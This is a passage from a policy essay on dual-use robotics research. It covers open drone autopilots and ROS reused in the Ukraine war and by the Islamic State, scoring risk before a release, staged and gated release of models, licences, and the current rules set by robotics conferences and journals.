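In another thread, *Does anyone know how well ArduPilot stands up against EW?*, a user asked about electronic warfare in Ukraine. Someone replying for the project declined to discuss military matters and said that the project took no part in any war. One user doubted that the Russians would have moral qualms. In a third thread, *Does anyone know if the cardboard Australian drones being used in Ukraine*, someone had heard that many Ukrainian pilots used ArduPilot. This is hearsay, but it suggests that the program was used in the war before the 2025 attack.

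Amanda Brock, who heads OpenUK, a British organisation that promotes open technology, thinks developers should not decide who uses their software or for what. She told Hamill that the open-source community leaves that judgement to lawmakers. Russia could use ArduPilot just as Ukraine did. In her view, restricting open software because of a drone attack would be like banning knives after a stabbing, and any limits should apply to particular uses rather than to writing code. Her comparison is fair for a general-purpose autopilot, which has far more peaceful users than violent ones, but it would be weaker for a program used mainly in weapons.

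### Betaflight on both sides of the front

Righetti and Boulanin report that Ukrainian manufacturers now widely use Betaflight, the racing-drone firmware inside Swift, in kamikaze drones, which crash into their targets and explode. These drones developed from hobbyists' racing drones. By May 2023, the Ukrainian non-profit Escadrone was making 1,000 a month for less than $500 each. The Warsaw research institute OSW (2025) attributes the spread of drones through Ukraine's forces to their low cost and ease of production. Both depend on the hardware at least as much as on the firmware.

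Russian forces rely on the same software. In the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences' *How software modifications affects drone warfare*, a master sergeant in the Swedish Armed Forces estimates that an "overwhelming majority" of the drones on both sides run on open programs such as Betaflight. This is one soldier's judgement, unsupported by a count, but it agrees with what Righetti and Boulanin report about Ukraine.

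The same article describes how organised the Russian reuse has become. The author knows of at least 25 modified builds of such software, not counting Ukrainian versions, and about four of them received regular updates during 2025. One Russian group began by collecting donations for army units and moved on to software in 2024. It then released new versions every month or even every two weeks, apparently with constant feedback from troops.

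The Russian groups no longer depend on Betaflight's volunteer developers, because they have their own copies of the code and their own programmers. If the volunteers took the code offline, the groups would lose later improvements, which might hurt them over several years but would hardly matter in the current fighting.

### PX4, from ETH Zurich to strike drones

PX4 is another open autopilot, and its creator took it into the defence business himself. Lorenz Meier developed technology for self-flying drones at ETH Zurich in 2008. Auterion, the company he later founded, credits him with the Pixhawk autopilot, the PX4 flight software and the MAVLink protocol for communicating with drones.

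The Israeli army also uses PX4, and the software has turned up in Ukrainian drones, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss-designed software steers kamikaze drones*, which draws on an investigation by the Swiss broadcaster RTS. ETH Zurich told RTS that the use of its work in war was regrettable but that it had no legal recourse. The university compared PX4 with Android, which any phone maker can adapt.

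Auterion started in 2017 with a focus on commercial drones but has since turned to defence. In *Auterion's CEO on drone warfare, interceptors, and the operating system for autonomy* (Biggs, 2026), Meier describes its product as "the operating system for warfare". The company sells kits that turn manually flown drones into AI-guided weapons, and DroneLife (2025) reported that soldiers had already used them in combat across Ukraine. *Auterion Airlogix Joint Venture secures German contract* (Prus) reports that Germany and Ukraine are also backing a contract for thousands of heavier strike drones, which Auterion produces with Airlogix.

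By Meier's own count, Auterion's total for 2026 had passed 100,000 systems by July. These are commercial products, and the count doesn't show how much of their software is open PX4 code and how much the company added. But the university project and the weapons are clearly connected, because Meier was responsible for both.

In July 2026, the Dronecode Foundation, the non-profit that looks after PX4, Pixhawk and MAVLink, announced in *Drone Industry Rallies Behind MAVLink-Military* that engineers from 14 companies had tested a military version of MAVLink at an Auterion factory. The new version is also open and remains compatible with the civilian protocol, which more than a million vehicles use. In its early years, PX4 fitted the broad definition of dual use, which covers only unintended harmful uses, but some of the people who maintain these tools now intend them for war.

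ArduPilot's developers refused to help with weapons, while PX4's creator built a company, Auterion, that develops software for them. Both autopilots ended up in Ukrainian drones. The developers' attitudes apparently had little effect on whether soldiers used the software, but probably had more on how well it suits them, since Auterion's customers get support and purpose-built features that ArduPilot's maintainers won't provide.

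### The military version of ROS

The United States military has built its own version of ROS, the shared software that much of civilian robotics runs on. Robotics and Automation News (2021) wrote that the government had been developing it for nearly a decade, so work began around 2012, when ROS was only a few years old. The U.S. Army's *GVSC Releases Open Source Robot Data Recording Tool* (2020) describes this version, ROS-Military or ROS-M, as a collection of military robot software that is based on the open-source ROS and that government and industry developers share and extend.

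The Army's use of the Robot Operating System (ROS) is the best-documented case of reuse, since the Army describes it openly. The makers of ROS also had contact with the Army. MilitarySpot reported that Brian Gerkey, then head of the foundation behind ROS, appeared on a panel with an Army robotics official. The Army has released its tool for recording robot data to the ROS community.

Aliotta (2021), in *Annually released, government-owned autonomous software plays key role in student competition*, explains that the Army's software library for self-driving ground vehicles builds on ROS-M and that more than 40 outside organisations had used the library. A month later, Aliotta (2021), in *Marines adopt Army autonomous software for ROGUE Fires*, reported that a version of the library drives ROGUE Fires, an unmanned truck that carries anti-ship missiles for the Marine Corps.

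Together, the articles imply that software descended from ROS has driven a missile launcher, though neither makes that connection explicitly. The software drives the truck but does not launch the missiles. The link may also be out of date. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the Marines have since invested $30 million in putting a commercial system from Forterra on the launcher, and a second company, Kodiak, has also won a contract for it. Those companies may or may not use ROS.

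The American military could have paid for its own framework, so ROS probably did little more than save it time and money. The military also didn't have to wait for ROS to mature, because its own engineers could finish developing it.

### The Islamic State

The Islamic State is the clearest case of misuse. Righetti and Boulanin, citing research reports from 2017 and 2022, write that it and other armed groups have used commercial drones with open software for almost a decade to wage war and carry out terrorist attacks in the Middle East. The only program they name is QGround, presumably QGroundControl, software for planning and monitoring drone flights. Meier also created it, and Dronecode now maintains it.

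The evidence that the Islamic State used drones is much stronger than the evidence that open software made a difference. Commercial drones come ready to fly with the manufacturer's own software, and Righetti and Boulanin don't try to separate the contribution of these drones from that of open software. Swissinfo adds that the United States warned its partners in the Middle East that the Islamic State could equip drones with PX4, but this warning is weaker evidence than a recovered drone with PX4 installed would be.

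The Islamic State didn't need a research laboratory for any of this. It could buy its drones and download a program that already worked.

### The companies' pledge of 2022

In 2022, images of robot dogs with guns on their backs were circulating online. That October, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree Robotics published an open letter opposing the practice. ProcessOnline's *Robotics companies call on policymakers not to allow weaponised robots* (2022) reprints it in full. The companies promised not to weaponise their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software they develop for advanced robotics, and not to support others in doing so. They also promised to review customers' intended uses "when possible" and look into technical features that might reduce the risk, and they asked lawmakers to prohibit misuse.

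The letter's signatories explicitly took no issue with "existing technologies" that states use to defend themselves and uphold their laws. The letter also doesn't cover robots designed as weapons from the start, because these are not general-purpose robots. Righetti and Boulanin call efforts like this very narrow in scope and would like roboticists to identify many more uses that should be off limits.

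Like ArduPilot's code of conduct, the pledge binds only the people who made it. A customer who bolts a rifle onto a robot dog breaks no promise unless he agreed to terms that forbid it. Boston Dynamics prohibits customers from arming its general-purpose robots, which gives the company grounds to refuse updates or sue. But it can act only if it finds out, and a robot can change hands several times before anyone arms it.

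A picture of an armed robot from one of the six companies would show that the pledge had failed to keep that machine unarmed, but not that the manufacturer had broken its promise. Showing that would take sales records or proof that the company had helped arm it. The letter set up no inspections, public reports or penalties, so outsiders have little chance of learning whether a company has complied.

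Open Robotics is in an especially awkward position because the American military had been building on ROS for about ten years when the organisation signed the pledge. It can keep its promise by declining to help with weapons, but any army can still download ROS, which is available to everyone.

### Humanoids in Ukraine

Foundation Robotics, a two-year-old company in San Francisco, has designed its humanoid robot, Phantom, for the military from the start. Phantom has been in trials with the US military and in a logistics pilot in Ukraine, according to Open Magazine's *Are Humanoid Robots the Future of Warfare or Just Expensive Science Fiction?* (2026), which relays BBC reporting. The company holds $24 million in US military research contracts. It wants Phantom to fetch supplies, scout, recover casualties and eventually carry weapons.

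Foundation's chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, argues that a humanoid robot can use tools, weapons and buildings made for people. He also claims that armed humanoids could keep soldiers out of the deadliest places and cause less collateral damage than air strikes, with a human always deciding whether to use lethal force.

In June 2026, Phantom still had no battery, was not weatherproof and could not get up after a fall. Its hands were too weak to fire a gun. Foundation is working on a second version with six hours of power and stronger wrists, and aims to build 40,000 robots a year by the end of 2027. Robert Griffin of the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition doubts that such machines can cope with open-ended uncertainty, and notes that soldiers have already outwitted AI systems by behaving unpredictably. Dean Fankhauser of the advisory firm Robozaps said that today's humanoids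 struggle even with basic warehouse work.

In September 2026, Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, called for the first confirmed battlefield result with a humanoid robot within six months (Parakilas, 2026, *Could humanoid robots replace soldiers on the battlefield?*). Parakilas points out that robots on wheels or tracks are simpler and cheaper, and harder to spot because they sit lower. They already carry supplies and evacuate the wounded in Ukraine. A humanoid would have to do something these robots can't, despite limited power and the jamming of its radio link. That seems unlikely at present for most jobs at the front, though a humanoid could be useful inside buildings with stairs and doors.

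### The kind of release that turns up in weapons

ArduPilot, Betaflight, PX4 and ROS are mature programs that large communities maintain. The Linux Foundation's *Drone & Flight Controller Firmware* counts 9,901 contributors to PX4 from 994 organisations, and more than 28,000 across ten such projects. Soldiers and volunteers mostly combine this software with cheap hardware, either commercial drones or drones assembled from standard parts.

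There is no evidence that a single research paper or video was decisive in any of these cases. Righetti and Boulanin's examples also involve software and commercial drones, along with reports that the American and Chinese militaries use Meta's Llama language models. They don't cite an attack or a weapon that depended on one publication.

However, the record would look somewhat like this even if papers mattered a lot, because software is much easier to trace. ArduPilot was recognisable in a video, and investigators can examine the program on a recovered drone. An engineer who uses an idea from a paper leaves no such evidence. If the next Phantom can get up after a fall, its designers might have learned how from published work such as the push-recovery study on the H1-2 or solved the problem themselves, and an outsider could hardly tell which.

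Research can also reach soldiers through software. The Linux Foundation describes the PX4 autopilot as the leading research platform for drones, so a method from a paper can become a PX4 feature and reach thousands of drones through an update, without their operators needing to see the paper. A list of programs found in weapons would then include the software but omit the paper's contribution.

The record is good evidence that maintained software gets reused, but only weak evidence that papers and videos are harmless. Righetti and Boulanin propose that a body such as the responsible-research committee of the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society should systematically document real cases, including which technology people used, where and for what. To help establish whether papers and videos are harmless, whoever documents the cases would also have to ask engineers what they had read, and military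 engineers may not want to answer.

### Whether Ukraine's use is misuse

The Islamic State's attacks on civilians were plainly misuse, since the harm was deliberate and wrongful. Ukraine's attack on the air bases is much harder to classify. Ukraine was defending itself against an invasion, and it targeted military aircraft that, as Brock put it, Russia would have used to kill Ukrainians. On that view, the harm was not wrongful, and the attack was military use but not misuse. Russia's defence ministry called it terrorism. ArduPilot's code of conduct rules out helping with any weapon, regardless of who is fighting or why.

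People who agree on every fact about an attack can still reach opposite conclusions about whether releasing the software did more good than harm, because they disagree about whether the attack was justified. If ArduPilot did help to destroy ten bombers, someone who thinks Ukraine was in the right should count this as a benefit of the release, while someone who thinks all armed use is wrong should count it as a harm.

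A developer also can't help only one side. Russian units fly with Betaflight too, so even a firm supporter of Ukraine has to weigh the software's benefit to Ukraine against what it adds to Russian attacks. Ukraine may have gained more, because it had less artillery and fewer soldiers, and OSW describes drones as its way of making up for both. But the size of that advantage is hard to estimate, and the Russian groups that keep modifying the software are working to reduce it. Free software and cheap drones tend to help whichever side has less money and fewer weapons, whether that is Ukraine resisting an invasion or the Islamic State fighting in Iraq and Syria.

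By refusing to take sides, ArduPilot avoids having to judge each war, and its volunteers, who come from many countries, could probably never agree on those judgments. The drawback, for anyone who believes Ukraine's cause is just, is that the project refuses a Ukrainian who asks for help with an armed drone as it would a Russian, even if the Ukrainian needs the help more.

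## Weighing the risk of a release and choosing how much to release

ArduPilot's volunteers can't take their autopilot back from people who have already downloaded it, but a laboratory that has just trained a new control policy can still choose what to release. It can post the video and withhold the code, or publish the paper now and the weights next year. To choose well, it needs to estimate the harm someone could do with each part and have some idea of how well the possible restrictions work.

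### Judging likelihood and severity

Righetti and Boulanin adapt a standard risk-management method to weigh the risk of a release. A team works out how someone might misuse its results, how likely that is and how much harm it would do. It then decides whether it can tolerate the risk and, if not, what to change.

Possible misuses are usually easy to list. For example, software for navigating by camera could guide a surveillance drone or a bomb. Basic research is harder to judge because it may have many applications that nobody has worked out yet.

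The likelihood of misuse depends on the kind of work, how mature it is, how the team shares it and who the intended readers are. These factors affect what a person would need to obtain, modify and misuse the work. A mature software package is closer to misuse-ready (usable for harm with little further engineering) than a theoretical paper. Code in a public repository is easy to get and change, while a precompiled library that exposes only a few functions is harder to change and a paper behind a paywall is harder to get.

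The team judges severity by who or what the misuse would affect, whether the harm would happen once in one place or recur over a large area, and whether the misuse would cause it directly or through a chain of later effects.

Righetti and Boulanin's list leaves out what a misuser could already do without the release, which is a serious gap. A team that follows the list would rate misuse of another free GPS autopilot as likely, although releasing it would give misusers almost no new capability. The team can fix this by scoring only how much the release raises the likelihood of misuse.

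Once the team has estimated the risk, it can accept the risk and release the work as it is, avoid the risk by pausing or not publishing, or mitigate it by making misuse harder or less harmful. Righetti and Boulanin also suggest transferring the risk, which means warning other researchers or a government. A warning may help a government prepare, but people who want to misuse the work can still download the files, so a warning works better alongside another measure than alone.

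### Multiplying two ranks

To combine the two judgements, Righetti and Boulanin give an example of a risk matrix. The team ranks likelihood $L$ and severity $S$ from 1 (low) to 3 (high) and multiplies them:

$$\text{score} = L \times S$$

The possible scores are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9. In the grid, 1 and 2 are low risks, 3 and 4 are medium, and 6 and 9 are high. The legend underneath has different bands, where 1 to 3 is low and may need no action or only basic controls, 4 to 6 is medium and needs measures to reduce the risk, and 6 to 9 is high and needs drastic reduction or avoidance.

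A score of 3 is therefore medium in the grid but low in the legend, and a score of 6 is high in the grid but falls into two bands of the legend. This makes four of the nine cells ambiguous, including the one for an unlikely catastrophe. Users can fix this quickly by choosing one set of bands.

Multiplying the ranks causes a problem that new bands won't fix. Ranks only put things in order, so a 3 needn't be three times as much as a 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that low, medium and high likelihood mean a chance of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 each year, and that low, medium and high severity mean 1, 10 and 1,000 deaths. A risk with medium likelihood and medium severity scores 4 and causes 0.1 deaths a year on average. A risk with low likelihood and high severity scores only 3 but causes one death a year on average. A team that dealt with its highest scores first would start with the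 smaller risk.

The matrix is still a reasonable way to record what people think and find out where they disagree. Its scores aren't measurements, so a team shouldn't rely on a difference of one or two points.

### An invented example with four releases

In this invented example, a laboratory has trained a flight policy for a popular small drone. The drone compares its camera picture with a satellite map, so it can reach a chosen point outdoors even when someone is jamming GPS. The laboratory could release a video only, a paper, the paper with code, or the code with trained weights. It asks a drone engineer and an arms-control specialist to score each option. Their scores are also invented.

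The two agree on likelihood and give the video a 1. The paper also gets a 1, because a reader would need real expertise and months of work. The paper with code gets a 2, and the code with weights gets a 3, because anyone who owns this drone could use it the same day.

They disagree about severity, though both read the policy reasonably. The engineer imagines one small drone carrying a small explosive charge and chooses 2. The specialist imagines someone sending thirty of them past the jammers that protect a power station, then doing it again the next week, and chooses 3.

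The laboratory then proposes two mitigations. If it publishes code with the paper, it will include only the simulation and leave out the program that connects the policy to a real autopilot. If it releases the weights, it will give them and the full code only to research groups that identify themselves and sign terms. The assessors guess that each measure lowers the likelihood by one rank.

| Release | Likelihood, before → after | Engineer's score (severity 2) | Specialist's score (severity 3) |
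|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 1 → 1 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 3 |
| Paper | 1 → 1 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 3 |
| Paper with code | 2 → 1 | 4 → 2 | 6 → 3 |
| Code with weights | 3 → 2 | 6 → 4 | 9 → 6 |

If the laboratory follows the engineer's assessment, it publishes the paper with the simulation code and offers the weights to identified groups. This is a medium risk that the laboratory has already taken steps to reduce. If it follows the specialist's assessment, the weights still score 6 after gating, which is high in the grid, so it probably withholds them. The specialist gives the video of a drone flying over a field a score of 3, and the laboratory may or may not have to act on that score, depending on whether it uses the grid or the legend.

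With only three ranks, the video and the paper also get the same score, although a competent engineer would learn far more from the paper.

Now suppose the engineer finds a free, well-maintained package that does the same job on the same drone. The likelihood added by any of the four releases falls to 1, so the engineer scores the full release 2 and the specialist scores it 3. Both might now approve it. Searching for such a package could take a day, while the two could argue about the power station for weeks, so I expect a sensible laboratory would search first.

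If the search finds nothing, the disagreement about severity remains. Righetti and Boulanin accept that such judgements are partly subjective and may differ among companies, academics, users and the possible victims of misuse. They recommend that people with different views assess the risk together, and that the team explain its decision so outsiders can follow the reasoning. The team also has to weigh the benefits, which the matrix leaves out. A mountain rescue service might badly want the weights for use in valleys with poor GPS reception, and the engineer could reasonably support an open release for that reason despite a score of 6.

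### The range between open and closed

Much of the thinking about partial release comes from generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranges the possibilities in six levels:

1. Fully closed: nobody outside the organisation can use the system.
2. Staged: the developer releases it gradually.
3. Hosted: people use it through a simple interface on the developer's servers.
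4. Cloud or API access: other people's programs can send it requests, and the developer can track and limit them.
5. Downloadable: people can run the model on their own computers, but some components stay private.
6. Fully open: everything is public, including the training data.

The more open a system is, the better outsiders can study it, but the less control its developer has over what they do with it. Keeping systems closed concentrates power in the few organisations that can afford to build them, which Solaiman considers a drawback.

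The risk of a release depends on more than its level. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) points out that the benefits and risks depend on which components are released together. According to *Beyond Release* (2025), access in practice also depends on whether people have the computing resources and find the system easy to use. The paper notes that a friendly interface can put even a closed model within reach of a malicious person with poor computer skills. In robotics, this would help explain why weapons builders favour maintained autopilots over research code that has been public for just as long.

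The two middle levels, where the developer keeps the model on its own servers, are the most attractive for preventing misuse because the developer can watch for it and cut people off. However, they suit only some robots. A hosted model can plan which objects a robot should pick up next, but the model that keeps a machine balanced or in the air usually has to run on board, where whoever has the robot also has the weights. A remote server would be far too slow to fly a racing drone like MonoRace, and the drone in the invented example would lose its server as soon as someone jammed the radio link.

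### GPT-2's staged release

The best-known staged release is that of GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). OpenAI feared that people would use the larger versions to fabricate news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

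*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI used the delay to look for misuse. OpenAI partnered with four research organisations, which studied, among other things, how extremists might use the model and whether people could detect its writing. It also monitored websites and forums with a history of disinformation. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but no clear cases of them sharing malicious code, and they seemed to know little about machine learning. The discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the discussion to media attention after the announcement, so OpenAI's warning had created some of the interest it was worried about.

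Meanwhile, a student at the Technical University of Munich replicated the model but decided not to publish it after talking to researchers. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that this was possible. By the time of the final release, Solaiman and colleagues no longer considered secrecy workable, since motivated people could reproduce the results.

The lack of visible misuse is hard to interpret. Perhaps the delay gave people time to prepare, or perhaps GPT-2 was never very dangerous. Solaiman and colleagues admit that OpenAI could also have missed the most capable misusers, since criminal groups and governments don't plan their operations on public forums.

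A leak can also end a staged release early. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through its own servers. Somebody leaked the weights 12 days later, according to Solaiman.

For a robot, the stages would probably be different parts of the work instead of different sizes of model. The laboratory in the example could publish the simulation code first, the code for real drones after six months and the weights after a year. But it would struggle to find out whether anyone had misused one part before it released the next. OpenAI could at least look for misuse on forums, whereas a laboratory would have to hear from the police or an army that somebody had recovered a drone running its software, which might happen years later or never. The delay also has to be long enough for defenders to prepare, and the owner of a power station may need years to replace its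 jammers, while a newspaper can warn its readers about fake articles within a week.

The developer is also a poor judge of how long to delay a release, since it wants either to publish or to keep a commercial advantage. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" that would decide who gets early access. Outside testers could then report unflattering results without fearing that the developer would cut off their access.

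### Leaving things out and asking who wants them

A team can also publish the paper but remove the details that would help a misuser most. Kaufmann and colleagues went further with Swift and withheld the full source code. In robotics, a small omission can delay a copier a lot. Without the Delft team's remedy for its overloaded accelerometer, a reader might crash many drones before finding the cause. But the omission would set honest laboratories back just as much, and reviewers would find it harder to check whether the method works. Omission makes most sense for details that few legitimate readers need, such as how the controller should adjust when a drone drops a load in flight, and it helps only until someone else publishes them.

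Righetti and Boulanin's list also includes differential privacy, which adds noise to data so that nobody can recover one person's record. This could protect people who appear in a robot's training recordings, but it doesn't make the robot less useful to an attacker.

Under gated access, people must identify themselves and accept terms before they get the code, model or data. Righetti and Boulanin suggest asking users to prove their identity through a trusted source and to state what they intend to do. The gene synthesis industry, which makes DNA to order, already does this routinely.

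Solaiman considers gates unreliable for anything that people can download, because an approved user can share a password or send the file to a friend. A gate should still deter someone who doesn't want his name on a list, and after an attack it gives investigators names to start from. It would do less against an army, which could apply through a company or university that looks harmless.

Gene synthesis companies can control access more easily than a robotics laboratory can, because their customers need a physical product and have to come back each time they want more. A user of a flight policy needs to get the file only once and can buy the drone from a shop that doesn't screen buyers. Gating would be much stronger if hardware sellers took part, for example by supplying robots whose software runs only for registered owners.

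Gating also gives power to whoever controls access. Righetti and Boulanin worry that laboratories, companies or governments might use gating as an excuse to close their research, and call for clear rules to prevent this. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that regulators, rather than developers, sort users into tiers according to whether they want to learn, explore or do advanced work. That would remove one conflict of interest, but regulators would need enough specialists to judge the requests, and a robotics student with an unusual project might wait a long time.

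### Weaker versions, safeguards and licences

A developer who removes a dangerous ability from a model before release is relying on that ability being hard to restore. For general robot models, which control many kinds of robot and can learn new tasks from a few examples, restoring it is getting easier. Physical Intelligence (2025), a robotics start-up, found that 1 to 20 hours of data were enough to adapt its model π0 to various tasks. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, July 2026) reported that Google's newest on-board model typically adapts to an unfamiliar two-armed robot with fewer than 200 examples.

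NVIDIA presented an even quicker method in November 2026. Its model GR00T 2 learns mainly from videos of people at work. Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in 40% of attempts at 50 tasks it had not practised when given no demonstrations, 71% after one demonstration per task and 95% after five. The five demonstrations came to less than three minutes of robot data, and retraining took about 30 minutes on a single gaming graphics card.

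These figures somewhat overstate how easily the model learns new tasks. NVIDIA chose the 50 tasks from those on which the model already exceeded 80% after five demonstrations, so a task picked at random could take much more work. A model can also be adapted to a new robot and still be unreliable on it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) reports that, in Google's own tests, the on-board model succeeded only 53.3% of the time on one unfamiliar arm, even with the most training data, and 75.6% of the time on another robot. These results all concern hands and arms, and a flight policy might be harder or easier to retrain. Still, a developer who removes a skill from an open model should assume that a competent user can restore the skill in days, and perhaps in an afternoon.

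Technical safeguards have a similar weakness. Geofencing, for example, stops a drone from entering forbidden areas such as airports, but if the code is open, a programmer can delete the check. Righetti and Boulanin themselves report that armed groups have used commercial drones and open software to get around no-fly zones. Safeguards are harder to remove from a finished product, where the manufacturer can lock the software and build the check into the hardware. These would stop a careless hobbyist and perhaps an angry neighbour, but an attacker can build a drone from parts without such locks.

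Unlike ArduPilot's code of conduct, which only its developers accept, a licence can legally bind everyone who downloads the work. If it forbids use in weapons, the owner can respond to a breach by revoking access, refusing updates or suing, as Righetti and Boulanin wrote in IEEE Spectrum. This won't deter a terrorist, but it might deter an arms company, because its customers and insurers would ask whether it had the right to use the software. A restrictive licence therefore works best against organisations that have something to lose in court, and only if the owner discovers the breach and can afford a lawsuit. Righetti and Boulanin concede that such self-made rules may not be legally strong enough to hold people to account, but they like that the rules could apply worldwide.

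None of these measures would keep the example laboratory's policy from a capable army for long. Leaving out the autopilot connection and restricting access to the weights could still delay a small group with no robotics engineer, which would have gained most from the full release.

### How companies release general robot models

The companies that build general robot models have chosen quite different levels of openness.

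Physical Intelligence released the code and weights for π0 in February 2025, along with software for retraining the model on other robots. Its public repository, *openpi*, now holds two more models: π0-FAST, which follows instructions somewhat better but takes about four to five times as much computation to run, and the improved π0.5. The base version of each model was trained on more than 10,000 hours of robot data. The company said it wanted to contribute to a shared effort and hoped for creative uses and larger public datasets. It warned that π0 "may or may not work for you", but did not mention misuse in its announcement.

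NVIDIA is nearly as open. In April 2026 it released GR00T N1.7, a model for humanoids, with public weights and instructions for adapting it to one's own robot (NVIDIA, 2026). In its *EARLY ACCESS* announcement, the company presented the new commercial licence as removing a barrier, since developers could now use the model in production.

The model's licence terms are unclear. NVIDIA's developer blog lists the licence as Apache 2.0, the permissive licence that ROS also uses. In *License not Apache 2.0 ?*, Hugging Face user hrayo712 pointed out that the model's own page named the NVIDIA Open Model License instead, and asked for clarification. The difference matters because only the NVIDIA licence limits what people can use the software for.

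NVIDIA's own licence lets people use, change and sell its models free of charge. Users lose these rights if they disable a safety guardrail without putting in a similar one. They must also obey export law and NVIDIA's *Trustworthy AI* terms, which prohibit any unlawful use, including illegal surveillance and harassment. Neither document mentions weapons or military use, so an army acting within the law could use GR00T under either licence. A gang that used it for a robbery would be breaching a contract, but that seems unlikely to deter people already willing to commit a crime.

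NVIDIA leaves the problem of misuse to developers. Its *GR00T-N1.7-ApplePnP-V1* (2026), the page for a version of the model that moves apples onto a plate, asks them to make sure that the model "addresses unforeseen product misuse". Developers know their own application best, but they can't control what a stranger does with the same weights.

The company plans to continue this approach. It has already published 100,000 hours of the video behind GR00T 2 for commercial and non-commercial use, and Jim Fan, its head of robotics, promised to release the weights in December 2026, along with the method for transferring skills between robots.

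Google restricts the models that move the robot more than the one that plans its tasks. The planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, also gives instructions to other models. Anyone can use it through Google's AI Studio website, but Google Cloud limits the version for business customers to an early-access programme, according to its *Gemini Robotics ER 2* page. The models that turn camera images into movements go only to early-access partners, and Google DeepMind distributes the on-board version only to "Trusted Testers".

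Google hosts the slow planning model and restricts access to the models that control motors, which is close to what someone worried about misuse would recommend. But Google doesn't give misuse as the reason. Its safety evaluations for the on-board model covered collisions, quality of motion and unfamiliar situations, which are mostly about accidents. Google DeepMind also notes that the model avoids the usual content risks of generative AI because it produces only physical actions, not text. That is true of insults and false claims, but someone could use the physical actions to hurt a person. The restrictions may just as well reflect commercial interests or the models being unfinished.

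| Model | What anyone can get | What the developer restricts | Is misuse given as a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, π0.5 (Physical Intelligence) | Code, weights, retraining software | No limits on use in the announcement | No |
| GR00T N1.7 (NVIDIA) | Code, weights, retraining software | Unlawful uses, if NVIDIA's own licence applies | No; developers are to deal with it |
| GR00T 2 (NVIDIA) | 100,000 hours of training video | Weights, until December 2026 | No |
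| Gemini Robotics ER 2 (Google) | Use through Google's servers | Weights | No |
| Gemini Robotics 2 and On-Device 2 (Google) | Descriptions and test results | Use by anyone but chosen partners and testers | No |

Hugging Face makes the open models easier to use, and its LeRobot library now includes GR00T N1.7. In a post by NVIDIA, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf calls open source the way a field turns research into something people can study, adapt and build on. By the reasoning in *Beyond Release*, adding a model to a popular library increases access to it even if the weights were already public. A risk assessment that ended when NVIDIA first posted the files would miss this increase in access.

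The companies may well have assessed misuse internally. Google says its safety, security and responsibility teams took part in developing the on-board model. Outsiders can't tell whether those teams considered misuse or what they concluded about it.

For now, open release of these models looks defensible. They tidy tables, fold laundry and assemble toys, often slowly, and a criminal would gain much less from them than from a free drone autopilot. This could change as the models learn to walk over rough ground and handle tools without help. Because retraining costs little, outsiders may find harmful uses before the developers do. If a company then restricts its next model, people will still be able to retrain the previous one.

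## The rules that conferences, laboratories, funders and export law apply now

Physical Intelligence and NVIDIA decided for themselves how much of their robot models to release, and a university laboratory can usually do the same. Righetti and Boulanin point out that robotics has no regulation of its own for dual-use research and little guidance. Researchers are still subject to more general rules from conferences, employers, funders and governments. Most of these rules call for researchers to consider possible harm or write about it. Export law is stricter and can make it illegal to send someone a file.

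### Robotics conferences and journals

The Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL) is one of the main places to publish learned control policies. For its November 2026 meeting in Austin, Texas, CoRL (2026) required a limitations section, where authors state their assumptions, the ways their method fails and possible fixes. It encouraged them to include everything others need to reproduce the work and to submit a video, preferably no longer than three minutes. The instructions don't mention misuse. An honest limitations section could even make misuse easier. For example, it might describe when a drone loses track of its position, which would help someone planning to fly one at a target.

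In its reviewer guide, CoRL (2026) tells reviewers to judge the significance and novelty of a paper's results and how well the paper establishes them. The organisers can reject a paper without review if it is off topic, breaks the formatting rules, reveals who wrote it or comes from authors who haven't supplied a reviewer. Possible harm isn't among these grounds, and the guide has no procedure for flagging it. The submission form or paper template could still include a question about harm.

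Even a strict question would cover only part of a release. The publisher of CoRL's proceedings doesn't take videos, so CoRL tells authors to put videos, code and datasets on sites such as YouTube and GitHub and link to them. A reviewer who objected to the code could ask the authors to remove the link, but the conference doesn't control the repository. CoRL also accepts papers that are already public as preprints. Live demos get a light check too. CoRL's *Call for demos* (2026) offers teams with an accepted paper a fast track that requires only a "lightweight proposal".

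Robotics: Science and Systems (RSS), another leading conference, has an ethics statement that covers honest publishing but doesn't mention misuse. In it, the RSS Foundation promises to follow the guidelines of the Committee on Publication Ethics, an association of editors and publishers, and describes its checks for plagiarism and for papers submitted to two venues at once.

The engineers' association IEEE runs ICRA, one of the largest robotics conferences, and several of the field's main journals. Its code of ethics commits members to put the safety, health and welfare of the public first, but this general duty doesn't set up a check on manuscripts. In *Navigating the dual use dilemma*, published in IEEE's own magazine, Spectrum, Righetti and Boulanin suggest that journals and conferences make risk assessment part of peer review, especially for high-risk applications. Their suggestion implies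 that such assessment probably isn't routine yet.

General science journals have had security policies for longer. At *Nature*, which published the Swift paper, editors can seek advice during technical review on a paper's possible effects on society, including threats to security. Editors at the *Science* journals, which include *Science Robotics*, refer papers with security concerns to a senior editor, who may consult outside experts. Both publishers developed these policies mainly for dangerous biology. An editor could apply them to a drone paper, but would first have to notice that it raised a security question.

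### Machine-learning conferences

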